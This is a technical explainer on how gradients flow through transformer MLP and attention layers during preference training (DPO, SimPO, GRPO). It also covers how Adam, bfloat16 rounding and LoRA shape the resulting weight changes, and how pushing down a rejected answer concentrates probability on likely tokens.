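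A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, uses its weights to compute the hidden state in a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Real models also normalize this vector at several points, which adds chain-rule steps that Katz and colleagues leave out for simplicity.

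An MLP consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input weights by the incoming vector and applies an activation function. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. The neuron then multiplies its output vector, a second set of weights, by the resulting activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Suppose the vector entering the toy model's last MLP is (−4, 11) and only one neuron is active, with input weights (−0.25, 0) and output vector (2, 1). Its activation is −4 × −0.25 = 1, so it adds (2, 1), which gives the hidden state from before, (−2, 12).

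The backward pass goes through the neuron in the opposite order:

1. The error signal at the hidden state is (−1, 0). The slopes for the output vector are this signal times the activation, which gives (−1, 0).
2. The error signal at the activation is the output vector times the error signal, entry by entry and added up: 2 × −1 + 1 × 0 = −2. A less active neuron would widen the gap.
3. ReLU passes this number on because the neuron is active. For an inactive neuron it would pass on zero, and none of the neuron's weights would get a slope from this position.
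4. The slopes for the input weights are −2 times the incoming vector, or (8, −22).

With the same step size as before, the input weights become (−0.242, −0.022), and the neuron's activation on this input falls from 1 to about 0.73. The output vector moves slightly, to (1.999, 1). The neuron's output favoured "Never" over "No", and the update weakens the neuron by changing its input weights along the vector that activated it.

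Katz and colleagues call this pattern "imprint and shift". In the first matrix of an MLP, which holds the input weights, an update adds or subtracts copies of the vectors the layer received. In the second matrix, which holds the output vectors, it adds or subtracts the error signal. They illustrated this with a single training step on a GPT-style model, toward the answer "Paris" for the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for". To interpret the vectors in the gradient, they multiplied them by the unembedding matrix and looked at which tokens scored highest. The vector imprinted on the first matrix corresponded to "team", while the second matrix shifted toward the vector for "Paris".

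The error signal also has to reach the blocks below. Since the MLP's output is added to its input, the signal arrives by two routes. Along the residual stream, it passes unchanged as (−1, 0). Through the neuron, it becomes the activation's error signal times the input weights, −2 × (−0.25, 0) = (0.5, 0). The program adds the two to get (−0.5, 0). The unchanged copy matters in deep networks because it carries the error signal from the logits past every block. As Katz and colleagues point out, this signal forms part of the gradient of every MLP in the model, down to the first.

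### A sum over positions

The toy calculation covers one position, but a model applies the same MLP weights at every position of the text. Each position has its own input and its own error signal, so the gradient of a weight matrix is

the sum over positions of (input at that position) × (error signal at that position),

where each term is an outer product. This form holds for every matrix in the network that multiplies a vector, including the unembedding matrix and the matrices inside attention.

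The gradient therefore contains much less independent information than its size suggests. Katz and colleagues prove that for a text of n tokens, the gradient of a matrix has a rank of at most n, so at most n pairs of vectors determine all its entries. An MLP matrix with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns has about 67 million weights. For a text of 50 tokens, 50 inputs and 50 error signals determine its gradient, and together they contain about one million numbers. A single answer therefore moves all 67 million weights in a small number of coordinated patterns, each tied to what the model computed at one position.

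The terms can also offset each other. If a weight's term is +3 at one position and −3 at another, its slope is zero and training on the answer doesn't change it, even though changing the weight would affect both predictions.

### How attention sends error to earlier positions

The MLP processes each position separately, so without attention a token's error signal would change only computations at the position that predicted it. Attention connects the positions. At each one, three weight matrices turn the incoming vector into a query, a key and a value. The model scores how relevant an earlier position is to a later one by multiplying the later position's query by the earlier position's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. A softmax turns the rescaled scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The layer's output at a position is the average of the values at that position and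 all earlier ones, weighted by the attention weights. A causal mask excludes later positions.

Suppose the output at position 3 is a weighted average of values, with 70% from position 1, 10% from position 2 and 20% from position 3 itself. A change in the value at position 1 changes the output at position 3 by 0.7 times as much, so in the backward pass the value at position 1 receives 0.7 times the error signal at position 3. When several later positions draw on the same value, the program adds up their error signals, each multiplied by its attention weight. Boué expresses this as a multiplication by the transposed table of attention weights, in which rows and columns are swapped. Error signals therefore move from later positions to earlier ones, the reverse of how information moves in the forward pass.

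Error also travels through the attention weights themselves, because the model could have made the token more probable by attending to different positions. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the exact slope for each score:

attention weight × (benefit of that position's value − average benefit),

where a value's benefit is the product of the value and the error signal, entry by entry and added up, and the average uses the attention weights. If the benefits of the three values are 2, 0 and 1, the average is 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6. The slopes for the scores are 0.28, −0.16 and −0.12. A step along them would shift attention toward position 1, whose value helps more than average. Like the entries of the error signal at the logits, these slopes add up to zero, since both come from a softmax.

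From the scores, the error signal continues to the query at position 3 and to the keys at all three positions. At the layer's input, the program adds up the signals from the queries, keys and values at each position, so an attention weight alone doesn't show how much error reaches an earlier position. In the example, position 2 receives little through its value, but its score has a larger slope than position 3's, even though position 3 has twice the attention weight.

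Prompt positions therefore get error signals from the answer's tokens, even though the answer's log-probability has no terms for the prompt's own tokens. An update can make an answer more probable by changing how the model processes the prompt many tokens earlier. With several blocks, the signal can also travel in stages, from the answer to one prompt position and from there to an earlier one.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) examines what this long-range error does in ordinary next-word training. A gradient that combines the losses at all positions can favour computations at one position that are useful only for later tokens, which is called pre-caching. Alternatively, the features that help predict the next token may also be useful later, which is called breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, the researchers used "myopic" training, which stops the error at one position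 from reaching the hidden states of earlier positions. Their results for small models like GPT-2 point toward breadcrumbs, with little pre-caching in natural language. So the error signal has a route through every attention layer, but we can't infer from this how much a model's behaviour depends on that route. The experiments also don't test preference training, where the signal starts from whole answers with positive and negative coefficients.

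The error signal reaches the embedding matrix at the bottom of the network. This matrix holds one vector per vocabulary token and supplies the first block's input. Only the vectors of tokens that occur in the text get a nonzero slope. In the unembedding matrix, the vectors of other tokens get one too, because every token in the vocabulary has a probability and so gets an entry in the error signal. Some models use one matrix for both purposes, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients from the two uses. The backward pass ends at the embedding matrix because the tokens are fixed text.

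### What credit to a weight means

A weight's credit for an answer is the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to that weight, with all other weights held fixed. Reinforcement-learning researchers also use "credit" in a different sense, when they assign it to the tokens or actions that led to a reward.

A weight's credit is always for a particular quantity. In the toy model, the weights in the "Yes" row have credit for the log-probability of "No", with slopes of 0.21 and −1.28, because lowering the logit of "Yes" would make "No" more probable. They have no credit for the difference between the log-probabilities of "No" and "Never", because a change in the logit of "Yes" changes both by the same amount. DPO trains on this difference, so it does not change the "Yes" row.

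A weight's credit also depends on the current values of other weights. The neuron in the example got slopes of 8 and −22 for its input weights because its output vector was (2, 1). With the same input weights but an output vector of (0, 1), the error signal at its activation would have been zero, and so would both slopes.

An actual update changes all the weights at once. For a small enough step, the total effect is the sum of each weight's slope times its change. In the unembedding-only step, this sum predicts that the log-probability of "No" will rise by 0.047, and the actual rise is 0.043. Credit therefore predicts the effect of a small change well, but a large slope doesn't by itself show that a weight causes the behaviour.

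### When both answers begin the same way

In many preference pairs, both answers begin with the same words. For example, the preferred answer might be "The total is 12 apples" and the rejected one "The total is 15 apples", where each word or number is one token. The log-probabilities of "The", "total" and "is", each given the prompt and the preceding words, are then terms in both answers' sums. Each term has the same gradient in both sums for every weight in the network, because the model, the preceding text and the next token are the same.

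DPO's two coefficients are equal and opposite, so the gradients of the shared opening, "The total is", cancel exactly. DPO therefore puts no direct push on those words, however large the coefficients are. The cancellation would not be exact if dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, switched off different parts in the two passes.

At the first token where the answers differ, the model predicts both "12" and "15" from the same hidden state, as with "No" and "Never" in the toy model. The probabilities therefore cancel, and the error signal is the coefficient times +1 at "12" and −1 at "15". Razin and colleagues use the same simplification in their theory, which assumes that the two answers differ at the first token. They extend it to answers with a shared opening by using the first tokens that differ instead.

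After that point, the cancellation is no longer exact, even where the words match again. The token "apples" follows "12" in one answer and "15" in the other, so the model computes different hidden states. Suppose these are (−2, 12) for the preferred answer and (−1, 12) for the rejected one, and that "apples" has an error signal of 0.1 in both. The slopes for its unembedding row are then (−0.2, 1.2) and (−0.1, 1.2), and subtracting the second from the first leaves (−0.1, 0). Most of the push on "apples" cancels, and the remainder comes from the difference between the two hidden states. In a real model, the probabilities of "apples" would usually differ too, so the error signals would not match either.

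SimPO's coefficients differ in size when the answers differ in length, so the pushes on a shared opening don't cancel exactly. If the preferred answer is twice as long as the rejected one, the downward push on each token of the opening is twice the upward one, and the net push is downward. If the preferred answer is shorter, the net push is upward. In policy-gradient training, the pushes on a shared opening cancel if all the sampled answers to a prompt begin with it, their advantages add up to zero, and the method weights tokens in short and long answers equally.

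The probability of a shared opening can change even when the direct push on it cancels exactly, because the model uses the same weights to predict "total" as to predict "12". An update that comes entirely from the later tokens therefore also affects the earlier predictions. The shared tokens also still contribute to each answer's own gradient and cancel only in the difference between the two gradients. The inner product of two answers' gradients is the sum, over all the weights, of one answer's slope times the other's. Yuan and colleagues show in simplified settings that it grows as the answers have more similar tokens. The larger this inner product is, the more a step that lowers the rejected answer's log-probability also lowers the preferred answer's.

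## From gradients to changed weights

Backpropagation computes a slope for each weight. The optimizer, the part of the training program that changes the weights, combines the slopes from many pairs and rescales them separately for each weight, so the change in a weight isn't simply proportional to its slope. The program then stores the new weights in a number format that may be too coarse to represent the change.

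### Averaging and clipping

A training program usually averages the gradients from a batch of preference pairs before it updates the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used batches of 128 pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO. Eight processes each handled one pair at a time and added up the gradients of 16 pairs before the weights changed.

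Averaging favours changes that lower the loss on many pairs at once. If a weight has slopes of +0.004, +0.002 and −0.003 on three pairs, its average slope is +0.001, so training decreases the weight. This lowers the loss on the first two pairs and raises it on the third. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have small coefficients in DPO, so they add little to the average.

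A batch with a few unusual answers can produce a very large gradient, and gradient clipping limits its effect. The program calculates the gradient's length by squaring all the slopes, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the length exceeds a limit, often 1, the program multiplies every slope by the limit divided by the length. For example, the slopes 3 and 4 have a length of 5, so with a limit of 1 they become 0.6 and 0.8. This keeps the gradient's direction, unlike PPO's clipping, which changes the direction by removing the push on individual tokens.

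### Adam's steps

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight. If g is the weight's slope in the current batch, they are

m = β₁ × (previous m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (previous v) + (1 − β₂) × g².

The programming library PyTorch sets β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.999 by default. Both averages start at zero and would be too small early in training, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far. It then subtracts

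learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

from the weight. The constant ε, usually 0.00000001, prevents division by zero.

On the first step, the corrected m is g and the corrected v is g², so the fraction is close to +1 or −1 for almost any gradient. With a learning rate of 0.000001, two weights with very different gradients move as follows:

| Gradient | Step under plain gradient descent | Adam's first step |
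|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000000001 | 0.00000100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000099 |

The first weight's gradient is a thousand times larger than the second's, but Adam's step for it is only 1% larger. Plain gradient descent would follow the gradient and change almost only the first weight. If these were the only two weights, Adam's step would be at an angle of about 45 degrees to the gradient.

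Each weight still moves in the direction that lowers the batch's loss, so moving all the weights together also lowers the loss if the step is small enough. But the size of a weight's credit no longer determines how far the weight moves. A weight that hardly affects the current pairs can move as far as one that affects them strongly, even if the first weight matters more for other prompts.

Adam also removes much of the effect of the coefficients' overall size. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies every slope on DPO's first step by five, but m and √v grow by the same factor, so the step is nearly the same. The coefficients still determine how much each pair contributes to the batch average. They also matter when they change during training. Because v adjusts slowly, a sudden drop in the coefficients leaves m small relative to √v for a while.

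On later steps, the size of a weight's update depends more on how consistent its gradients are than on how large they are. If the gradient stays constant, the weight moves by the full learning rate at each step. If it alternates between +0.001 and −0.001, the values largely cancel in m but not in v, which averages their squares, so each step shrinks to about 5% of the learning rate.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that with the default settings no Adam step can exceed ten times the learning rate. The largest step was only 6.57 times the learning rate even for an artificial sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by gradients of 1. They expect steps in real training to stay near the learning rate, though they did not measure this directly. The bound does not include weight decay,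 an optional extra pull on each weight toward zero.

The learning rate therefore sets roughly how far each weight moves. Mukherjee and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0000005 in their DPO run. Miahi and Belilovsky used 0.000003 for GRPO, where rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. They say reinforcement learning typically uses rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than pre-training.

### Steps that are too small to store

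Most developers run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with seven bits for the fractional digits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 (1/8,192) apart. If an update moves this weight by 0.000001, the result rounds back to the old value.

If the program stores the weights only in bfloat16, rounding deletes the update, and even a thousand such updates would leave the weight unchanged. In the usual mixed-precision setup, the program adds each update to a 32-bit copy of the weight, so small steps add up, and rounds that copy to bfloat16 whenever it runs the model. A weight that starts exactly on a bfloat16 value has to move half the distance to the next value, about 0.00006, before it rounds to that value. This takes about 60 steps of 0.000001 in one direction,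 and until then the model computes with the old value.

The spacing grows with the size of the weight, so small weights change much sooner than large ones.

| Weight near | Distance between bfloat16 values | Steps of 0.000001 in one direction before the stored value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0039 | about 1,950 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 60 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 1 |

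Miahi and Belilovsky measured the effect while training five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values didn't change. The median weight in these models has a magnitude between 0.010 and 0.018, so a single step at their learning rate is usually far too small to change it. Even with a 32-bit copy of the weights, which they used when training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, over 99.4% of the rounded values stayed the same at each step.

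This mechanism is not specific to GRPO, so it should also apply to training on preference pairs. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that updating bfloat16 weights directly requires a larger learning rate than updating a 32-bit copy, to compensate for the increments lost in rounding. Its experiments include DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

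### LoRA and the changes it allows

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits in advance how training can change the weights. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two smaller matrices, B × A. Only B and A are trainable. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Every entry of W + B × A can still change, but not independently, because each row of B × A is a weighted sum of the eight rows of A.

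A rank-1 adapter would be enough for the first DPO step on the toy model's unembedding matrix, because both changed rows moved along the same hidden state. A second pair with a different hidden state would usually require a second vector, so a rank-1 adapter could only approximate the combined change.

LoRA can also take a different path from full training, even if its rank is high enough for the change that full training would make. If G is the gradient for the full matrix W, then by the chain rule the gradient for B is G times the transpose of A, and the gradient for A is the transpose of B times G. Developers usually start B at zero so that the adapter has no effect at first. The gradient for A is then zero on the first step, so only B changes. Adam adds to the difference from full training because it rescales the gradient entries for B and A separately, rather than those for W.

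In practice, the restriction often reduces performance very little. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which LoRA with low ranks, even rank 1, matched full training in reinforcement learning. The paper also compares standard LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that trains the strongest components of the original matrix. On maths problems, with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, PiSSA showed no clear gain over standard LoRA, and at high learning rates its training often collapsed earlier. Which directions are trained can therefore matter, as well as how many.

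### How many stored weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues found that preference training and reinforcement learning leave most stored weight values the same, even though full training can change every weight. They compared published models before and after such training and counted two bfloat16 values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. In the ten models of their main comparison, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. They call the unchanged share update sparsity.

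The result depends partly on the tolerance. The table compares the standard tolerance with a much stricter one.

| Model | Method | Unchanged within 0.00001 | Unchanged within 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |

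The tolerance matters only for weights smaller than about 0.002, because above that size neighbouring bfloat16 values are more than 0.00001 apart. For small weights, it can hide large relative changes. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although the two values are about 134 bfloat16 steps apart. They used a relative tolerance instead, which is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical. With this test, in a mostly newer set of models, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Reinforcement learning therefore still left more weights unchanged than SFT did, but the high percentages in the original comparison do not hold for every model.

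The 4.8% of weights that changed in the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model still amount to more than 3 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread over nearly all the weight matrices, with normalization layers as the main exception. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a less even pattern in 7-billion-parameter models, where most of the changes from reinforcement learning were in the middle layers. Neither pattern shows which of the changed weights matter for a particular behaviour. Studies of toxic neurons address that question.

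The changes were also close to full rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank in four models. This doesn't show that the models needed high-rank changes, so it doesn't contradict LoRA's success at low ranks. Rounding can raise the rank of a change. If training adds the same amount to all four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, the change has rank 1. If rounding then hides the change in one entry, the remaining change has rank 2, the maximum. Rank also counts weak components the same as strong ones.

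Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the weights that had changed was enough to reproduce the results of full training. They trained a model in full, recorded which weights had changed, and trained it again from the same start with all other weights frozen. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights in the two trained models agreed within 0.00001, and all agreed within 0.0001. The average score on five reasoning tests was 41.9% with restricted training and 40.3% with full training. PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method, gave similar results, with 90.5% agreement and a higher score for the restricted version.

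The test scores are better evidence than the agreement between weights. In the published 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, 81.4% of the weights are within 0.00001 of their values before DPO, so most weights would also pass the agreement tests in a comparison with the pre-DPO model. The experiment shows that the model can reach similar scores without changes to the other weights, but choosing the subset requires a complete training run first.

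### Rounding and the position of the changes

Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 70% of the weights in their PRIME run as untouched throughout training. But a comparison of saved bfloat16 models can't distinguish a weight that had no gradient from one that moved too little to round to a new value. When Zhu and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity without improving performance. Many of the weights that look unchanged have therefore moved slightly.

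*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) adopts this account, in which the 32-bit update can be nearly dense while about 99% of the bfloat16 values sent to the program that generates answers stay the same. Miahi and Belilovsky likewise attribute the sparsity to rounding combined with small learning rates. But both papers cover changes over one or a few steps, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after whole training runs, over which small steps can add up. The weight near 0.02 needs 60 steps in one direction to change its bfloat16 value. If the direction were random at each step, it would need about 60², or 3,600, because the typical distance then grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Rounding can therefore hide most of the changes in a run of several hundred steps or more only if most weights keep reversing direction.

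Zhu and colleagues think rounding amplifies the effect, and they look for its cause in the pretrained model. In their account, reinforcement learning takes small steps, the structure of the pretrained weights steers those steps toward certain parts of each matrix, and rounding to bfloat16 hides the changes elsewhere. They examined one block in each of five models that different developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and methods. For each pair, they took the weights that had changed in at least one model and computed the share that had changed in both. This share averaged 55% to 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also found more overlap than chance would produce, including between a DPO model and a PRIME model.

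Rounding alone would produce some of this overlap, since small weights change easily in every run. Zhu and colleagues did find more small weights among the changed ones than expected by chance. They also found fewer "principal" weights, which are the largest entries in a simplified, low-rank version of the matrix. The same shortage of principal weights appeared in Llama models trained with DPO and SimPO.

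To test whether the pretrained structure causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues rotated or rearranged the attention matrices in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without changing its outputs. After training, the changed positions in those layers overlapped with those from an unmodified run no more than chance would predict, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high. This shows that the positions depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged. But the test doesn't separate the effect of structure from that of rounding, because rotation also changes the size of individual weights, and so how far each must move to survive rounding, while rearrangement puts the small weights in new positions.

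Training only selected weights gave further evidence. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, updating only the half of the weights ranked most principal made training much slower. Updating only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, came close to matching full training, both during the run and in final accuracy. But principal weights tend to be large, so rounding may have caused part of the difference here too.

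### Cancellation and a few hard pairs

A different explanation applies only to preference pairs. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, derive sparse updates from the DPO loss itself. They assume that the model stays close enough to its starting point for each pair's margin to change linearly with the weights:

m ≈ F · (change in weights),

where F, the pair's gradient feature vector, is

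F = beta × (gradient of log p(y+) − gradient of log p(y−)),

with both gradients computed at the start and then held fixed. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. DPO then becomes logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes, with F as the input for each pair. Under continuous gradient descent, the total change in the weights is proportional to

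the sum over pairs of A × F,

where A is the pair's factor σ(−m) added up over the whole of training. An easy pair whose factor quickly falls to 0.01 adds only about 1 to its A over the next 100 steps, while a hard pair whose factor stays at 0.4 adds 40.

Sasaki and Sato also assume that a single change in the weights would give every pair a positive margin. A known result for logistic regression then implies that, if training continues indefinitely, the direction of the total change depends only on the hardest pairs. If F is also close to zero for most weights, the update combines a few pairs, each of which affects few weights.

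They checked both parts. In five models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries of F were near zero, compared with 4–20% for the gradient of the preferred answer alone. They attribute the difference to tokens that the two answers share, which cancel out. They also tracked the share of A's total that belonged to the top tenth of 1,000 pairs. On two GPT-2 models, this share rose from about 11% after one epoch (one pass through the data) to 40–44% after 1,000 epochs. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it rose from 11–12% to 44–52% within three epochs.

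These measurements support the description of the gradients better than they explain why the weights didn't change. Sasaki and Sato analyse plain gradient descent, but Adam can take a full-sized step even when the gradient is near zero. The concentration on hard pairs also takes several passes through the data to develop, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained their Tülu model for only one epoch. After one epoch in Sasaki and Sato's runs, the top tenth of pairs still had little more than a tenth of the total.

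Even if only a few pairs are hard and each has a sparse gradient, the sum of their gradients may not be sparse. For GPT-2 Medium, Sasaki and Sato's bound means that up to 11 of 100 pairs can be decisive, and about 5% of the entries of F are not near zero. If each pair affected a different 5% of the weights, 11 pairs would affect 55%. The sum is sparse only if the pairs affect many of the same weights. Sasaki and Sato also note that cancellation may weaken or vanish when the two answers share few tokens.

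Their account is more useful for predicting how separate preference updates interact. On the GPT-2 models, they measured how far an update from one dataset pointed along the gradients of another. This overlap was 11 to 35 times smaller with DPO than with SFT. When they added two separately trained updates to GPT-2 Medium, performance also fell less with DPO. These comparisons depend on the slopes and don't require the stored weights to stay exactly the same.

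### Data close to the model's own answers

The most direct evidence against attributing sparse weight changes to the DPO loss comes from methods that don't use it. Mukherjee and colleagues found that rejection fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged. In Zephyr-7B-beta, which they classify as a DPO model trained on data far from its own distribution, only about 7% of weights were unchanged. They conjecture that sparsity arises mainly when the training answers resemble those the model already generates, because it generated them or because developers first applied SFT to similar data.

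They also found that a drift penalty made little difference. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO had 69.8% of its weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Gradient clipping had little effect too. Longer training reduced the share of unchanged weights, but in the PRIME run it levelled off at around 80%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps.

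The conjecture rests on the intuition that a model needs little adjustment to text it already assigns high probability. Small gradients alone can't explain this, because Adam largely ignores their overall size, but gradients from the model's own answers also tend to cancel. If a program samples answers from the model and gives them all the same coefficient, the expected gradient is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient. Only selecting better answers pushes the weights in a consistent direction. The slopes of many weights would then keep changing sign from batch to batch, which can let rounding hide most of the movement over a long run. Answers in an unfamiliar style would push many weights the same way batch after batch, so the stored values would change.

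This would reconcile the data explanation with the rounding explanation, but the published comparisons don't establish it. Mukherjee and colleagues relied partly on released models, which can differ in learning rate and training length as well as data. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that reinforcement learning typically uses smaller learning rates than SFT, which alone would leave more bfloat16 values unchanged. A cleaner test would be to train one model several times with the same loss, learning rate and number of steps, vary only the source of the answers, and compare the 32-bit weights as well as the rounded ones. If answers from elsewhere moved the 32-bit weights much further, the data would explain at least part of the difference.

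## Finding where the removed probability goes

When training makes both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely, other text becomes more likely, but the preference pair doesn't show which text. To find it, we have to work out how lowering the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of answers that aren't in the training data.

### One downward push through a softmax

Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens, A, B, C and D, the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. Pushing a token down reverses the signs of the error signal that would push it up. With a step size of 1 on the logits, pushing D down changes its logit by 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 and raises every other logit by that token's own probability, which is 0.70 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.09 for C.

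All three of these logits rise, but only A becomes more probable, because a token gains probability only if its exponential grows by a larger factor than the sum of all the exponentials. The sum grows by a factor of 1.76, while A's exponential grows by a factor of exp(0.70), or 2.01, B's by 1.22 and C's by 1.09.

The table also shows the effect of applying the same push to B or to A. The last row gives the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability.

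| Token | Start | Pushing D down | Pushing B down | Pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.877 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

When training pushes down D, A gains 0.103, but D had only 0.010 to lose, so over 90% of A's gain comes from B and C, which the training example doesn't mention. When training pushes down B, A gains most of what B loses, plus some probability from C and D. Only pushing down A raises the probability of all the other tokens.

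A simple rule covers all three cases. For a small step, a token other than the pushed one gains if its probability is greater than

(sum of all the squared probabilities) − (probability of the pushed token).

The squared probabilities here add up to 0.538, so a token gains from a push on D only if its probability is above 0.528, and from a push on B only if it is above 0.338. For a push on A the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. The threshold is also low when the probabilities are nearly even. With four tokens at 0.25 each, it is zero, and a push on one of them raises the other three equally.

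A step size of 1 is large. The DPO step in the toy model with "No" and "Never" had an effective step size of 0.148, and a push of that size on D would raise A only from 0.700 to 0.717. But training takes many steps, and each step that makes A more probable also raises the threshold for the others.

### Why the effect appears after the answers diverge

DPO always pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. At the first token where the two answers differ, the probabilities in the two error signals cancel. So if B is the preferred token and D the rejected one, a step of size 1 raises B's logit by 1, lowers D's by 1 and leaves A's and C's unchanged. The probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.523, 0.407, 0.067 and 0.003, which is a large gain for B and a loss for A, the most likely token.

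From the next position on, the hidden states differ, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Suppose the preferred answer is "The total is 12" and the rejected one is "The total is 15, roughly speaking". Training pushes down "roughly" and "speaking" at hidden states that don't occur in the preferred answer, so no upward push offsets it there. If "roughly" has a low probability after "15", the calculation for D applies, and the most likely continuation gains probability while the rest lose it. Because the weights are shared, part of this change carries over to the preferred answer.

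### The three factors in a change of probability

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this concentration of probability the squeezing effect. They start from a general formula for how one small training step on one text changes the model's predictions on another:

change in log-probabilities ≈ learning rate × (conversion) × (kernel) × (error signal).

The error signal is measured at the logits of the trained text. The kernel multiplies the gradients of the logits on the trained and observed texts, so it measures how much a weight change that moves the logits on one also moves them on the other. The conversion turns the resulting changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and it depends only on the model's current probabilities for the observed text. For a particular answer, the product of the three factors is the gradient inner product, which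 predicts whether that answer's probability rises.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the network processes the two digits similarly. Its predictions for images that look very different hardly change. For DPO, the formula has one kernel for the preferred answer and another for the rejected one, so raising the preferred answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's can affect a third answer by different amounts.

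To apply the formula to many steps, they assume that the relative influence of one text on others stays fairly stable during training. They checked this assumption directly on the digit network. For language models, the full kernel required too much computation, so they tracked only a lower bound on its size.

The proof of the squeezing effect covers a model much simpler than a transformer, in which a trainable matrix turns a fixed feature vector into logits for a single prediction. In this model, a gradient step that pushes one label down always lowers that label's probability and raises that of the most likely other label. Three other trends are not guaranteed: likely labels tend to gain probability, unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the pushed-down label is less likely.

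The last trend needs some care. In the four-token example, C falls to 0.056 when the push is on the unlikely D but only to 0.061 when it is on B, which is consistent with the trend. But A gains more from the push on B, because B has more probability to lose.

In a simulation with 50 labels, Ren and Sutherland started from a distribution with most of its probability on labels 5 to 11. Lowering the probability of label 11, the most likely one, moved that probability mainly to labels 6, 9 and 10. Lowering the probability of label 42, which was about 0.00001, raised label 11 and lowered all the others. They compare the first case to on-policy DPO and the second to off-policy DPO.

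### Tracking answers that the data never mentions

Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 examples from the Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback preference data. They prepared probe responses for 500 of the prompts and measured the log-probabilities of these responses every 25 updates. The probes included the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings by ChatGPT that kept either the meaning or the format, preferred answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and shuffled words.

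Throughout SFT, the log-probability of a prompt's preferred answer rose. The log-probabilities of rephrasings and other fluent text rose slightly and then fell, while those of shuffled words fell from the start. Preferred answers to other training prompts also kept becoming more likely, even though the model never saw them paired with this prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain hallucinations in which a model answers one question with material from another.

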